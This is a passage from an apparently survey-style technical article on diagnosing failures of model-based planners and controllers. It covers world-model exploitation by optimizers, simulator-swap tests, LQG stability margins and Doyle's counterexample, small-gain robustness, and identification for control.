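Δ = ‖Φ(o) − z_goal‖² − ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

which is the true cost minus the predicted cost. A large positive gap means that the model rates the plan as much better than it is. On 50 unseen trajectories in PointMaze with DINO-WM, gradient planning steadily lowered the predicted cost but barely changed the true one, so the gap grew. CEM had practically no gap, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that sampling appears more robust to model error.

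This result is compatible with the losses on Wall because the tasks differ. Both groups used DINO-WM and the same CEM settings, and they agree about PointMaze. When Tian and colleagues ran CEM there, its final plan kept all 50 of the problems it had solved. But the result does not extend to CEM in general. Agrawal and colleagues also ran CEM on Wall and report 82% success, but they let the agent replan up to ten times, which gives it a chance to recover from a bad plan.

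The gap and the adversarial rate complement each other. The gap requires no definition of success, works as easily with gradient planners as with sampling planners, and can reveal growing optimism before any plan fails. However, its units depend on the encoder, so gaps from different models cannot be compared. We should also expect the optimizer's curse alone to produce some positive gap, and an error shared by all candidates widens the gap without affecting which plan is chosen. The adversarial rate counts only errors that make the planner fail a problem it would otherwise have solved.

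### Trained policies and language-model simulators

A similar test for a policy trained inside a model is to save the policy at intervals during training and run each version both in the model and outside it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies that fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes but in all 80 episodes under real physics, even though the learned simulators were accurate on held-out recordings.

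Language models now simulate websites, text games and other environments in which agents plan or train. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists several systems that search through simulated web pages before acting. The closest test to Tian and colleagues' is in *From Word to World* (2025), where an agent acts inside a language model that predicts the environment's responses, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is high when trajectories made in the model still work on replay. It was 96%, 91% and 92% in three structured text environments. In an open-ended environment with search results, it was 56% for a GPT-4o agent and rose to nearly 100% when the rollouts started from real results. The ratio also depended on how closely the agent's behavior matched the training data, so it may fall when an optimizer moves away from those data.

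*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) builds on this protocol with a pairwise version of the ratio. *EnvSimBench* (2026) compares a language model's predictions with transitions from executable environments, and warns that agents trained in hallucinated environments optimize against corrupted rewards. These tests measure how faithful a simulator is, but they do not check whether real success falls as search effort increases. No equivalent of the adversarial rate seems to exist yet for language models that simulate web or software environments.

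An engineer could fairly easily test whether a planner exploits its simulator if the real environment can run in a sandbox. The simulator would rate sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidate plans for the same task, and the engineer would run the top-rated plan from each set in the sandbox. If predicted success keeps rising with the number of candidates while real success falls, the planner is exploiting the simulator.

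### Replacing the model with the real simulator

A planner can also fail with a perfectly accurate model, because the cost function favors the wrong outcomes or the search never tries a plan that works. To separate these cases from exploitation, researchers let the planner predict with the simulator instead of the learned model. For each candidate plan, they save the simulator's state, execute the plan, score the result and restore the state. Prediction errors can explain only the failures that disappear when the planner uses the simulator.

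Alrasheed and colleagues compared exact predictions with their learned model in a planner that used five-step rollouts. When the target was five steps ahead, the planner succeeded 92% of the time with exact predictions and 76% with the learned model. When the target was twenty steps ahead, the rates were 41% and 40%. Exact predictions therefore raised success by up to 16 points when the target lay within the rollout, but by only about one point when it lay far beyond. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters had a lower validation loss but could not guide the planner any farther ahead.

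The comparison is imperfect because the two planners minimized different objectives. The learned model's planner compared latent vectors, while the simulator's planner compared the true positions of the hand and the objects. This makes the failure on far targets more informative, because it occurred even with exact predictions and exact positions.

The planner failed because a five-step rollout was too short to show progress toward a target twenty steps away. Alrasheed and colleagues checked this by scoring an expert's recorded actions against 100 random action sequences. On a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps ahead, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's actions when the rollout was five steps long, but none did when it was twenty steps long. When the planner kept the short rollout but sampled ten times as many candidates, it still succeeded in 0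 of 60 episodes on three tasks it had previously failed.

#### When the search finds nothing

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, made a cleaner replacement. They replaced only LeWM's learned predictor with the simulator, keeping the encoder, the latent cost, the CEM budget and the replanning schedule. Over 600 episodes per task, success on Cube rose from 66.2% to 76.8%, so exact predictions removed about a third of the failures. Success on TwoRoom fell from 87.7% to 85.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

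Gao and colleagues then looked at the candidate plans. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures on Cube and 86 of 87 on TwoRoom, no candidate logged in either of the agent's two rounds of planning reached the goal. When some candidates did reach it, the cost nearly always ranked one of them first. Gao and colleagues concluded that the search was the bottleneck. To support this, they kept the learned model and the cost but started the search from a recorded action sequence with a similar start and goal. Success rose to 88.3% on Cube and 98.2% on TwoRoom.

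They also prove a bound on what a search can find. Suppose a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, the plans that work fill a ball of radius ε at an unknown place, and all other plans have the same cost. A search that tries n plans and then returns one finds a working plan with probability at most

(n + 1) · c_m · ε^m

where c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. For m = 10, ε = 0.1 and the usual 9,000 candidates, this is about two in a million. Tripling the number of candidates only triples that figure, so a search that does not improve with a moderately larger budget may still be too weak.

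The bound assumes that the cost gives no guidance until the search hits the target. CEM uses cost differences between failing plans to decide where to sample next. If the cost is flat or slopes the wrong way, the candidates move away from the plans that work, and the engineer finds no good plan in the population. A population can therefore lack good plans because of the cost as well as the search.

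#### When the cost points the wrong way

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found such a cost in the same world model. A reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Poor predictions were not the problem, since the planning horizon was at most 25 steps, and even 75 steps ahead the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

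Singh then encoded images of known positions and compared latent distance, which the planner minimizes, with true distance. The average latent distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.0 for those 60 to 80 units apart, and 20.7 for those 100 to 120 units apart, but it fell to 19.9 beyond 150. Far from the goal, latent distance therefore gives the planner almost no guidance and can even fall as the agent moves away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started.

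Replacing only the cost function fixed most of this. Measuring distance between positions decoded linearly from the latent state raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Using a small network trained to predict how many steps separate two frames raised it to 98%. The network measured spatial distance less accurately than the linear readout, but it predicted about 24% more steps between equally distant points if the wall lay between them. The cost function needed to reflect how hard a place is to reach, and straight-line distance ignores the wall.

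Errors in a learned cost can also mislead the planner. With the weights released by LeWM's developers, which gave less accurate predictions, the linear readout raised success from 14% to 70%, but the network raised it only to 34%. Singh had first trained the network on encodings of real frames, and its error was 74% higher on states predicted by the model. Training it on both encodings and predicted states reduced that increase to 11%, but the linear readout still performed better. After any change to the cost, it makes sense to repeat the test that executes the plan after every iteration.

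Singh tested one simple environment, with 50 episodes per condition and one training run per model. The results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who seem to have used the nearer goals, which a single plan can reach. For those goals, Singh's learned cost raised success only from 47 to 49 episodes out of 50. In TwoRoom, the search can therefore be the main limit on success when goals are near, and the cost when they are distant.

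#### Checking the simulator

The replacement test depends on restoring the simulator exactly. Gao and colleagues had to drop PushT because its physics engine kept cached information about contacts between objects, which made the restored state invalid. With a workaround, the ordinary planner's success fell from 94% to 30%, so the results no longer described the original task. Alrasheed and colleagues guarded against inexact restoration by replaying the same actions from the same saved state and checking the result.

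They also tested the opposite replacement, a predictor with random weights. Given the same nearby subgoals, it succeeded in 0.8% of episodes, compared with 75.8% for the trained predictors. The trained predictors' success therefore did not come from the subgoals and the search alone.

### Deciding which part to fix

An engineer who has a working plan, from a demonstration or an earlier iteration, can sort most failures by cause without restoring a simulator's state thousands of times. The engineer executes that plan and the planner's final plan from the same start, then compares their predicted and true costs. If the model predicts a lower cost for the working plan, the search missed it. If the model predicts a lower cost for the failing plan but the working plan's true cost is lower, the prediction is wrong. If the failing plan's true cost is also lower, the cost function is wrong.

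If a goal is beyond the planner's horizon, the first part of a demonstration can replace the working plan. One planner can have all three faults, as Cube suggests, so the comparison needs enough failed problems to show which fault is most common. A cost function that is correct at the goal but flat everywhere else will make the search look weak, and improving the cost function may then help more than enlarging the search.

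| | Wrong prediction | Wrong cost | Weak search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted costs favor | the failing plan | the failing plan | the working plan |
| True costs favor | the working plan | the failing plan | usually the working plan |
| As the search continues | predicted cost falls, true cost stalls or rises | both costs can fall while success does not improve | the search never reaches a working plan |
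| With the simulator in place of the model | success recovers | failures remain | failures remain |
| What to change | the data, the model or how far the planner may trust it | the cost, or the horizon over which it applies | the starting point of the search, or its budget |
| Example | Wall, DINO-WM: corrected labels raised success from 39% to 82% | TwoRoom, distant goals: a new cost raised success from 26% to 98% | Cube, LeWM: starting from recorded actions raised success from 66% to 88% |

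## Testing how much model error the closed loop can stand

The tests described so far measure how much harm a model's present errors do, but not how close the system is to failing. If a motor later weakens by 10%, or a camera starts delivering images one frame late, the model will have errors it did not have during the test. Control engineers calculate how much additional error a closed loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Researchers in optimal control gave this little attention until the 1970s, when controllers that were optimal for their models turned out to tolerate very little error.

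### LQR and LQG

These controllers solve the simplest problem in optimal control, in which the plant is linear, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with state x and action u. The cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu added up over time, where the matrices Q and R weight the penalties on deviations of the state from zero and on effort. If the controller can measure every state variable exactly, the best action is a fixed multiple of the state, u = −Kx, and the engineer finds K by solving a standard matrix equation. This controller is called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). A planner with a linear world model, a quadratic cost, an unlimited horizon and a perfect optimizer would choose the same actions.

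Usually the sensors measure only some of the state variables, with noise. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control therefore adds a Kalman filter, which runs the model alongside the plant and corrects its estimate of the state whenever a measurement differs from the prediction. The controller multiplies this estimate by the same K. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower expected cost. But the model is now used both to calculate K and to make the filter's predictions for as long as the controller runs.

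Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount two design studies that unsettled the field around 1975. In the first, which was classified, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in nonlinear simulations of moderately rough seas. The second concerned the F-8C Crusader, a jet NASA was using to test digital flight control. The published account of that study acknowledged "certain theoretical weaknesses" and called for pragmatic changes to the theoretical design. Safonov and Fan blame both disappointments on neglect of stability margins.

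This diagnosis is less certain for the aircraft. The MIT design, a multiple-model controller, ran several LQG controllers for different flight conditions and blended their commands according to how well each condition explained the data. Athans (1984), its principal investigator, writes in *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124* that the algorithm did "several strange things that we could not explain", and that two doctoral theses did not explain them either. Honeywell's design, reputedly the most conservative of the parallel designs for the F-8C, was the only one that eventually flew successfully.

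### Gain, phase and delay

A sine wave fed into a stable linear plant comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled by a factor called the gain and lagging by a fraction of a cycle called the phase. The gain margin is how far the plant's gain can differ from the model's before the closed loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate. The tolerable delay is the phase margin, in radians, divided by the frequency at which a signal passes once around the loop without growing or shrinking.

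Engineers who designed one loop at a time had long relied on these margins, but optimal control theory had no equivalent for plants with several inputs. In 1975 and 1976, researchers at MIT proved that LQR has large margins on such plants. The loop stays stable as long as every action has at least half its modeled effect, with no upper limit, even if several actions are off at the same time. Alternatively, each input can lag by up to 60 degrees more than the model predicts. Whether LQG had similar guarantees remained open until 1978, when John Doyle showed that it has none, using an example small enough to check by hand.

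### Doyle's counterexample

The plant has two states, one action and one measurement:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The factor m is the true strength of the action, which the model takes to be 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², accumulated over time. The optimal controller applies u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark the filter's estimates. The filter corrects the rate of change of both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and the predicted y. The two numbers are

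f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The closed loop is stable if all the roots of a certain fourth-degree polynomial have negative real parts, which requires every coefficient to be positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m, and they give the conditions

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q = σ = 1, both f and d are 4.24 and their product is 17.9. The first condition requires m to be above 0.875, and the second requires it to be below 1.056. Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but do not guarantee it, and the exact condition raises the lower limit to 0.92. So this optimal controller fails to stabilize the plant if the action is about 6% stronger or 8% weaker than in the model.

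Heavier optimization makes matters worse. A larger q penalizes deviations more, and a larger σ makes the filter follow the measurements more closely. Engineers had often used both as informal ways to make a design less sensitive to error. Solving the exact condition for several values gives:

| q and σ | Unstable if the action is stronger by | Unstable if it is weaker by |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
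| 1 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.95% |

Even the least aggressive design in the table has margins too small for practical use, and both margins approach zero as q and σ increase together.

The filter causes this instability. If both states are measured exactly, LQR with q = 1 keeps the same plant stable as long as the action has at least 47% of its modeled strength. In LQG, the filter predicts the effect of every action with m = 1. When the plant responds more strongly, the estimate has an error that depends on the controller's recent actions, and the controller then acts on that estimate. Many stability proofs for MPC assume exact measurements of the whole state, so they do not cover this case.

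The margins depend heavily on where the designer assumes the noise enters. In Doyle's example, the disturbance enters both states at once, and no choice of σ gives good margins. At σ = 10¹², the loop tolerates an increase of only two parts in ten million in the strength of the action's effect. If the designer assumes instead that the disturbance enters only where the action does, the margins are just as poor at σ = 1 (0.91 to 1.08). But at σ = 10⁶ the loop tolerates anything from 0.52 to 6 times the modeled strength, and at σ = 10¹² it has practically recovered the LQR margins. Exaggerating the noise sacrifices some optimality on the model, and only calculating the margins shows whether it made the loop more robust.

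LQR is itself vulnerable to delay. On this plant, raising q from 1 to 1,000 increases the phase margin from 62 to 87 degrees but reduces the delay the loop can tolerate from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds, because the loop becomes much faster. A robot that plans from camera images always has some delay, so its designer cannot rely on a large phase margin alone.

### Vanishing margins at LIGO

The problem still turns up. LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, uses feedback to keep its mirrors aligned, and this feedback adds noise to the measurement. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) computed LQG controllers for one of the alignment angles, using a plant model and noise spectra from the Hanford detector. All had phase margins below 10 degrees, where 30 is the usual minimum. At some frequencies, the closed loop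 amplified signals up to about 70 times as much as at low frequency. Such a controller would be unusable because the detector's operating conditions drift.

They kept the LQG objective but limited the height of that peak, using a bound from H-infinity control, which optimizes for the worst case. If the closed-loop gain never exceeds γ, the phase margin is at least 1/γ radians, so a limit of 1.27 guarantees 45 degrees. They reached margins of about that size, but the noise rose as they tightened the limit. Even so, in the calculations, the best controllers lost about a tenth as much detection range as the hand-tuned one in use, at the same phase margin. This comparison also depends on a model of the detector.

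### The small-gain test

Gain, phase and delay are three of the ways a plant can differ from its model. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, covers any error of limited size. Two stable systems connected in a loop remain stable if the product of their gains is below 1. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If a signal returns at 0.9 times its size after each trip around the loop, the total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times the original. At a factor of 1 or more, the total can grow without limit.

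To apply the theorem to model error, the engineer writes the true plant as the model times (1 + Δ), where Δ is the relative error at each frequency. The rest of the loop, as seen from the error, has a gain |T|, the closed-loop gain that the LIGO designers limited. For a model P and a controller C with one input and one output,

T = PC / (1 + PC)

If the controller stabilizes the model, the loop remains stable for every stable error that satisfies

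|T| · |Δ| < 1 at every frequency

The test is exact when nothing is known about the phase of the error. Once the product of |T| and the error bound reaches 1 at some frequency, some error within the bound destabilizes the loop. In Doyle's example with q = σ = 1, |T| is largest at frequency zero, where it equals df = 17.9. The test therefore allows a relative error of up to 1/17.9, or 5.6%, which matches the upper gain margin found from the polynomial.

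The allowed error usually depends on frequency, because models describe slow behavior better than fast behavior. Skogestad (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, assumes an error of 20% for slow changes in a distillation column, rising to about 100% near one radian per minute and to 200% beyond. That allows for, among other things, a delay of about a minute. For a closed loop that responds with a time constant of 1.43 minutes, the test gives:

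| Frequency (radians per minute) | Allowed error | Closed-loop gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The product peaks at 0.53, so the loop would remain stable with nearly twice the assumed error. At 10 radians per minute the model may be wrong by 196%, but this does no harm because the controller hardly responds there. But if the engineer makes the loop about three times faster, |T| is still large where the model is poor, and the product reaches 1.

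### Why inverting the model fails

A loop can pass this test and still perform terribly. Skogestad demonstrates it on the same column, which separates a mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. The controller has two actions: the reflux L, liquid returned to the top, and the boilup V, vapor produced at the bottom. Once the column has settled, small changes in these flows change the share of the light component in the two products by

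top = 0.878 L − 0.864 V

bottom = 1.082 L − 1.096 V

When L rises and V falls by the same amount, both products change a lot, with a gain of 1.97. When L and V rise together, their effects nearly cancel, and the gain is 0.014. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest, is 141.7 here.

Suppose the operator wants to change the top product by 1 and leave the bottom product alone. Inverting the two equations gives L = 39.9 and V = 39.4, two large flows whose effect on the products comes largely from their difference of 0.5. If the valves deliver 20% more reflux and 20% less boilup than the controller commanded, the difference grows to 16.4, and the column would settle at a change of 14.8 at the top and 17.3 at the bottom. Feedback eventually corrects this, but in Skogestad's simulation both products overshot to about 6 before returning to 1 and 0. Without the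 valve errors, the same controller moved the top smoothly to its target without disturbing the bottom.

An alternative is a controller with a separate, equal loop for each product, which doesn't compensate for the weak direction. The valve errors hardly affected it, but its time constant was 30 minutes for changes in the weak direction and 0.2 minutes for changes in the strong one. A controller optimized for the worst case came close to meeting the specification by compensating for only part of the imbalance.

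The details of the error matter as much as its size. If both flows are 20% too large, the loop only responds 20% more strongly, which does no harm. The damage requires errors in opposite directions. A high condition number also doesn't always mean that such errors will do damage. When Skogestad let the controller set the flow of the top product directly instead of the reflux, the condition number was still 70.8, but the inverse controller worked well despite 20% errors, because an error in the boilup no longer caused a change in the strong direction.

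The column's model was deliberately crude, but in *LV-Control of a High-Purity Distillation Column*, Skogestad and Morari (1988) repeated the study with a realistic nonlinear simulation and again found that controllers that invert the model are too sensitive to model error. A planner that searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome inverts its model numerically. If the model predicts that two large, opposing actions will nearly cancel and leave exactly the desired result, nothing steers the search away from them unless the objective penalizes large actions.

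### When planning on the estimated model is nearly optimal

After all this, certainty equivalence may look reckless, but for small errors it is remarkably good. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove this for linear plants with quadratic costs. If no matrix in the estimated model is off by more than ε, and ε is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller costs more than the truly optimal one by at most

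C · ε²

for a constant C that depends on the plant. Halving the model error cuts this bound to a quarter. Since estimation errors typically shrink as one over the square root of the number of samples, the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of samples.

A small model error ε shifts the controller's gain K by an amount proportional to ε. The cost is flat in K at the optimum, so it rises only with the square of that shift, and therefore with ε². For example, in a one-dimensional plant whose next state is x + u plus noise, with equal weights on state and action, a model that overstates the strength of the action by 10% produces a controller whose cost is 0.14% above the minimum. If the model overstates it by 20%, the cost is 0.54% above the minimum, about four times as much.

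Mania and colleagues compare this with an earlier robust design that explicitly allows for the error. Its guarantee holds for much larger errors, but its bound on suboptimality shrinks only in proportion to ε. Caution does more harm than good when the model is good, but the certainty-equivalent controller may not even stabilize the plant if the model is mediocre.

The condition "small enough" is strict. For LQG, the theorem requires ε to be below a quantity that includes the factor 1/Γ¹¹, where Γ is one plus the largest norm among the plant, controller, filter and cost-to-go matrices. At Γ = 3, that factor is about six in a million. Real loops probably tolerate far more error, since the proof gives up tightness for simpler expressions, but the theorem does not establish how much more.

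This is compatible with Doyle's result that no single margin holds for all LQG designs, because Mania and colleagues give each design its own tolerance. That tolerance shrinks as Γ grows or as the closed loop settles more slowly. Doyle's example likewise leaves some margin for every finite q and σ, 5.6% in one case and 0.01% in another. An engineer can plan as if the model were right when its error lies well inside the margin, but knowing whether it does requires measuring the margin.

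### Measuring the margins of a learned planner

An agent that plans with a neural network has no T to calculate, but an engineer can measure its margins by adding known errors to the loop and increasing them until it fails:

1. Run the complete agent, with its usual replanning, on at least 100 pairs of start and goal in a simulator, and record the success rate and the true cost.
2. Multiply every action by a factor m on its way from the planner to the simulator, leaving the world model as it is. Try values on both sides of 1, such as 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.05, 1.1, 1.25 and 2.
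3. Scale the components of the action separately, including some up and others down at the same time.
4. Return to m = 1 and deliver each action one control step late, then two, then more.
5. Perturb the observations with noise, a constant offset, a change of brightness or a camera shifted by a few pixels. Add slow and fast oscillations too, because a loop can tolerate one and amplify the other.
6. Plot success and true cost against the size of each perturbation, and note where success first falls below a level fixed in advance, such as 90% of its original value.

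The second step imitates an error that occurs in practice, as when the faulty Wall labels amounted to a gain error of 2. The third comes from the distillation column, where equal errors in the two flows were harmless but opposite errors were not.

The results are useful only when compared with the errors expected in use. If the robot's motors vary by 10% between units and the success rate collapses at m = 1.06, the agent isn't ready, however well it does at m = 1. With 50 attempts per setting and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is seven percentage points, so a single drop of that size doesn't show that the agent has reached its limit. Using the same starts, goals and random seeds at every setting makes small differences easier to see.

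The test is also worth repeating with different search budgets, planning horizons and action penalties. Doyle's table suggests checking whether a more thorough search raises success at m = 1 but narrows the range of m over which the agent succeeds. If it does, the extra optimization has used up margin. A plot of success against m for each budget would show both effects, whereas a benchmark score at m = 1 would show only the improvement.

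Engineers have long tested controllers by varying the plant. Stengel and Marrison did this to compare ten controllers, designed by very different methods, for a benchmark problem from the 1990 American Control Conference. They treated up to six plant parameters as uncertain and scored each controller on stability and performance. This scoring works the same way for any design method, so an engineer can also use it to compare a sampling planner, a gradient planner and a trained policy on one task. For a learned planner, the parameters to vary would be physical ones such as mass, friction and contact stiffness.

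### What a passed test leaves unproved

A margin calculated for a linear loop is proven to hold for every starting state and for signals of any size, because doubling the input to a linear system doubles the output and changes nothing else. A network lacks this property, so the planner may tolerate m = 1.2 near the middle of a table but fail at m = 1.05 near the edge, where the model had less training data. It may also fail at 1.1 and succeed at 1.2, because a small change in the starting point can make the search settle on a different plan.

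The column shows how much margins can vary even in a well-understood plant. Skogestad and Morari calculated that one loop of the simple controller could stand a delay of 1.93 minutes at the operating point they had designed it for. With a less pure top product, the same controller could stand only 0.13 minutes, because the plant responded far more strongly. An engineer who had tested only the first operating point would have overestimated the margin at the second by a factor of 15. Controlling the logarithms of the impurities instead of the compositions removed most of the difference.

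Statistics can fill part of this gap. If 300 runs with randomly drawn starts and perturbations produce no failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This holds only for conditions drawn the same way as in the test, and 1% may be far too high for a machine that makes thousands of decisions a day. Random runs are also unlikely to hit the worst case. Skogestad gives this as a main weakness of simulation, because even for a plant with two inputs, finding the combination of input and model error that causes trouble can take a great deal of time.

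The small-gain theorem applies to nonlinear systems, so in principle it could certify a learned planner. But it requires upper limits on how much the model error and the rest of the loop can each amplify any signal, and the product of these limits must be below 1. Experiments give only lower limits, because the largest amplification seen so far may not be the largest possible. Engineers can derive upper limits from a network's weights, but for large networks these are usually too loose to meet this condition.

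If an agent keeps learning while it acts, each update changes the loop that the engineer tested. Adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves during operation, came with stability proofs in the 1970s. Athans reports that the assumptions behind those proofs always fail in practice, because every real plant has fast dynamics that the model omits, and that these dynamics can make the loop unstable when combined with persistent disturbances. The engineer therefore has to measure the margins again whenever the model, planner or cost function changes.

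## Collecting data and fitting the model for control

If a planner's margins are smaller than the errors expected in use, its designer can make the planner less aggressive or the model more accurate. More data of the same kind may not improve the model. Until about 1990, most control engineers fitted the best model they could and then designed a controller as though that model were the plant. Many then began to choose the experiment and the fitting criterion to suit the controller, an approach called identification for control. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) reviews the first 15 years of this work. The main lesson is that a model too simple to reproduce the plant exactly must be wrong somewhere, and that the experiment largely determines where.

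### Where a simple model puts its errors

Let G₀ be the response of a linear plant at frequency ω (its gain and phase) and G the response of the model. Given plenty of data, the model with the smallest average squared prediction error is the one that minimizes

∫ |G₀ − G|² · (Φᵤ / Φᵥ) dω

where Φᵤ is the power of the input at that frequency and Φᵥ the power of the noise. This form assumes that the input does not depend on the noise and that the engineer has described the noise correctly in advance.

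The fitting criterion sums, over all frequencies, the model's squared error multiplied by the input power and divided by the noise power. An error at a frequency that the input never contained adds nothing to the sum, however large it is.

Suppose a plant has a gain of 1 for slow changes and 0.2 for fast ones, and the model uses a single gain g for both. If 90% of the input power is slow and the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, the best fit is g = 0.92. If 90% is fast, the best fit is g = 0.28. More samples from the same experiment would not change either value.

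Noise adds a second error, which does shrink with more data. For a model of order n fitted to N samples, the variance of this error at each frequency is roughly (n/N) · Φᵥ/Φᵤ, where Φᵥ and Φᵤ are the power spectra of the noise and the input. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times the data, or four times the input power at that frequency. Gevers warns that this approximation, derived for models of very high order, can mislead when the model is simple.

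A world model behaves similarly, with regions of the state and action space in place of frequencies. A region that contains 1% of the recorded transitions gets about 1% of the weight in training, even if every good plan must pass through it.

### A good fit and a bad controller

Gevers's *Modelling, Identification and Control* takes up a standard comparison of three simple systems. The first, written 1/(s + 1), settles toward a constant input with a time constant of one second. The second has an additional lag of a tenth of a second. The third, 1/s, accumulates its input and never settles. All three have the same controller, which multiplies the difference between target and output by 100.

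| System | Output 2 seconds after the input steps from 0 to 1 | Response to a new target with feedback of gain 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(s + 1) | 0.86, leveling off at 1 | 99% of the target within 0.05 seconds, no overshoot |
| 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)) | 0.85, leveling off at 1 | 58% overshoot, oscillating five times a second |
| 1/s | 2, rising without limit | 99% of the target within 0.05 seconds, no overshoot |

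Suppose the plant is the second system and the engineer models it as the first. The gain that works smoothly on the model makes the plant oscillate, even though the model fits very well without feedback, with step responses that never differ by more than 0.08. Now suppose the plant is the first system and the model is the third. Any engineer would reject this model based on its step response, but the controller performs almost exactly as the model predicts.

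At a gain of 100, the controller reacts within hundredths of a second, when the plant has barely begun to level off. A model that never levels off therefore does no harm, but one that omits a lag of a tenth of a second does a great deal. According to *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (Gevers, 2000), the model has to be very accurate near the crossover frequency, at which a signal passes once around the loop without growing or shrinking, but its error for constant inputs can be huge.

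Philips's compact disc player is a practical example. Two motors keep the laser on the track and in focus. A complete model of the mechanism would have an order of about 150, and a controller based on it would have been too complex to use. Gevers reports that engineers instead fitted a model of order 16 to 2,000 samples recorded with a controller running, using a criterion chosen for control, and that the resulting controller performed excellently.

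### Collecting data with the controller running

The difference between how the real loop and the modeled loop respond to a target is

(G₀ − G) · C · S₀ · S

where C is the controller, S₀ = 1/(1 + G₀C) and S = 1/(1 + GC). The last three factors are therefore the weights that the fit should give to the model's error. If the engineer varies the target while the controller is running, the plant's input automatically contains the factor C · S₀. The engineer only has to filter the data by S. Minimizing the ordinary prediction error then also minimizes the error in the loop's behavior, at least when noise is negligible.

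Gevers illustrates the benefit with a simulated plant that is stable under any feedback gain below 2.2. The task is to use 1,000 samples to find the highest gain that is safe with 95% confidence. Over 100 repetitions, data collected without feedback gave an average answer of 1.36. Data collected with a feedback gain of 1 gave an average of 2.04, and the answers varied less.

Both experiments disturbed the output equally, but feedback suppressed the plant's slow swings, which allowed a stronger test signal. The published settings imply that input power was about 65 times as high with feedback. That advantage is fair if the limit is how much the product may vary, as in a chemical plant, but smaller if the limit is what the actuators can do.

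Engineers also try to choose the best test signal, but the best experiment depends on the plant, which they do not yet know. For one control objective, the best experiment requires running the optimal controller, which is what the engineer is trying to find. A practical compromise is to fit a rough model to data from a first experiment and use it to design the second. Gevers cites two benchmark studies in which this saved a good deal of experiment time or input power. Such savings matter because model development often accounts for an estimated 75% of the cost of an advanced control project.

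### When the data cannot determine the model

Data from a running controller can also be uninformative. Suppose a plant's next output is a·y + b·u, where y is the current output and u is the action, and the controller always applies u = −0.5y. The next output is then (a − 0.5b)·y, so the data determine only the value of a − 0.5b. If the true values are a = 1 and b = 1, each output is half the previous one. A model with a = 0 and b = −1 fits the data just as well, but it has the wrong sign for the action's effect. A planner using this model would do nothing, because the model predicts that the output returns to zero by itself, but the plant's actual output would stay where it was.

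Small random changes to the action resolve the ambiguity. An extra push of 1 raises the plant's next output by 1, whereas the wrong model predicts a fall of 1. An input is persistently exciting if it keeps varying enough to determine all the model's parameters. One sine wave reveals two numbers, a gain and a phase, so fitting a linear model with 2n parameters generally takes at least n sine waves.

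If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, a world model trained on its data can reach a low prediction loss even though the data don't show what any other action would have done. When an agent collects its own training data, its designer therefore has to keep some randomness in its actions, even if the agent already performs well.

### Identify, redesign, repeat

The best data come from running the controller that the engineer has not yet designed. The usual way around this is to iterate:

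1. Run the plant with the present controller, vary the target enough to excite it, and record the inputs and outputs.
2. Fit a new model, filtering the data so that the errors that matter to the present loop count most.
3. Design a new controller on that model.
4. Check that the new controller is close enough to the old one to be safe, and install it.
5. Compare the measured performance with the prediction. If the two differ too much, or if the performance is inadequate, start again.

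The slides *Iterative modeling & control design* describe such a sequence at a sugar mill. The engineers fitted a model to data from the existing controller and designed an LQG controller with some protection for its margins. The measured variation was much larger than they had expected. Because modeling was expensive, they kept the model and changed the cost function to give more weight to frequencies where the measured variation exceeded the prediction. After two adjustments they identified a second model. The sequence took two models and five controllers.

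In practice, most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds. Gevers reports that schemes typically diverged only when engineers kept iterating beyond those rounds.

Alternating between collecting data and fitting the model can diverge because each fit treats the data as fixed, even though the resulting controller changes the data collected next. Suppose the model has one parameter, and data collected with a controller based on the value φ are best fitted by 3 − 2φ. If φ is 1, the next fit also gives 1. But an engineer who starts at 1.1 gets 0.8, then 1.4, then 0.2, twice as far from 1 each time. Moving only halfway to each new fitted value gives 0.95, 1.025 and 0.9875, which converges to 1.

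A sequence that settles does so at a model that best explains the data from its own controller, but another model of the same complexity may lead to a better controller. Gevers and two colleagues proved in 1995 that these schemes do not in general reach the best achievable performance.

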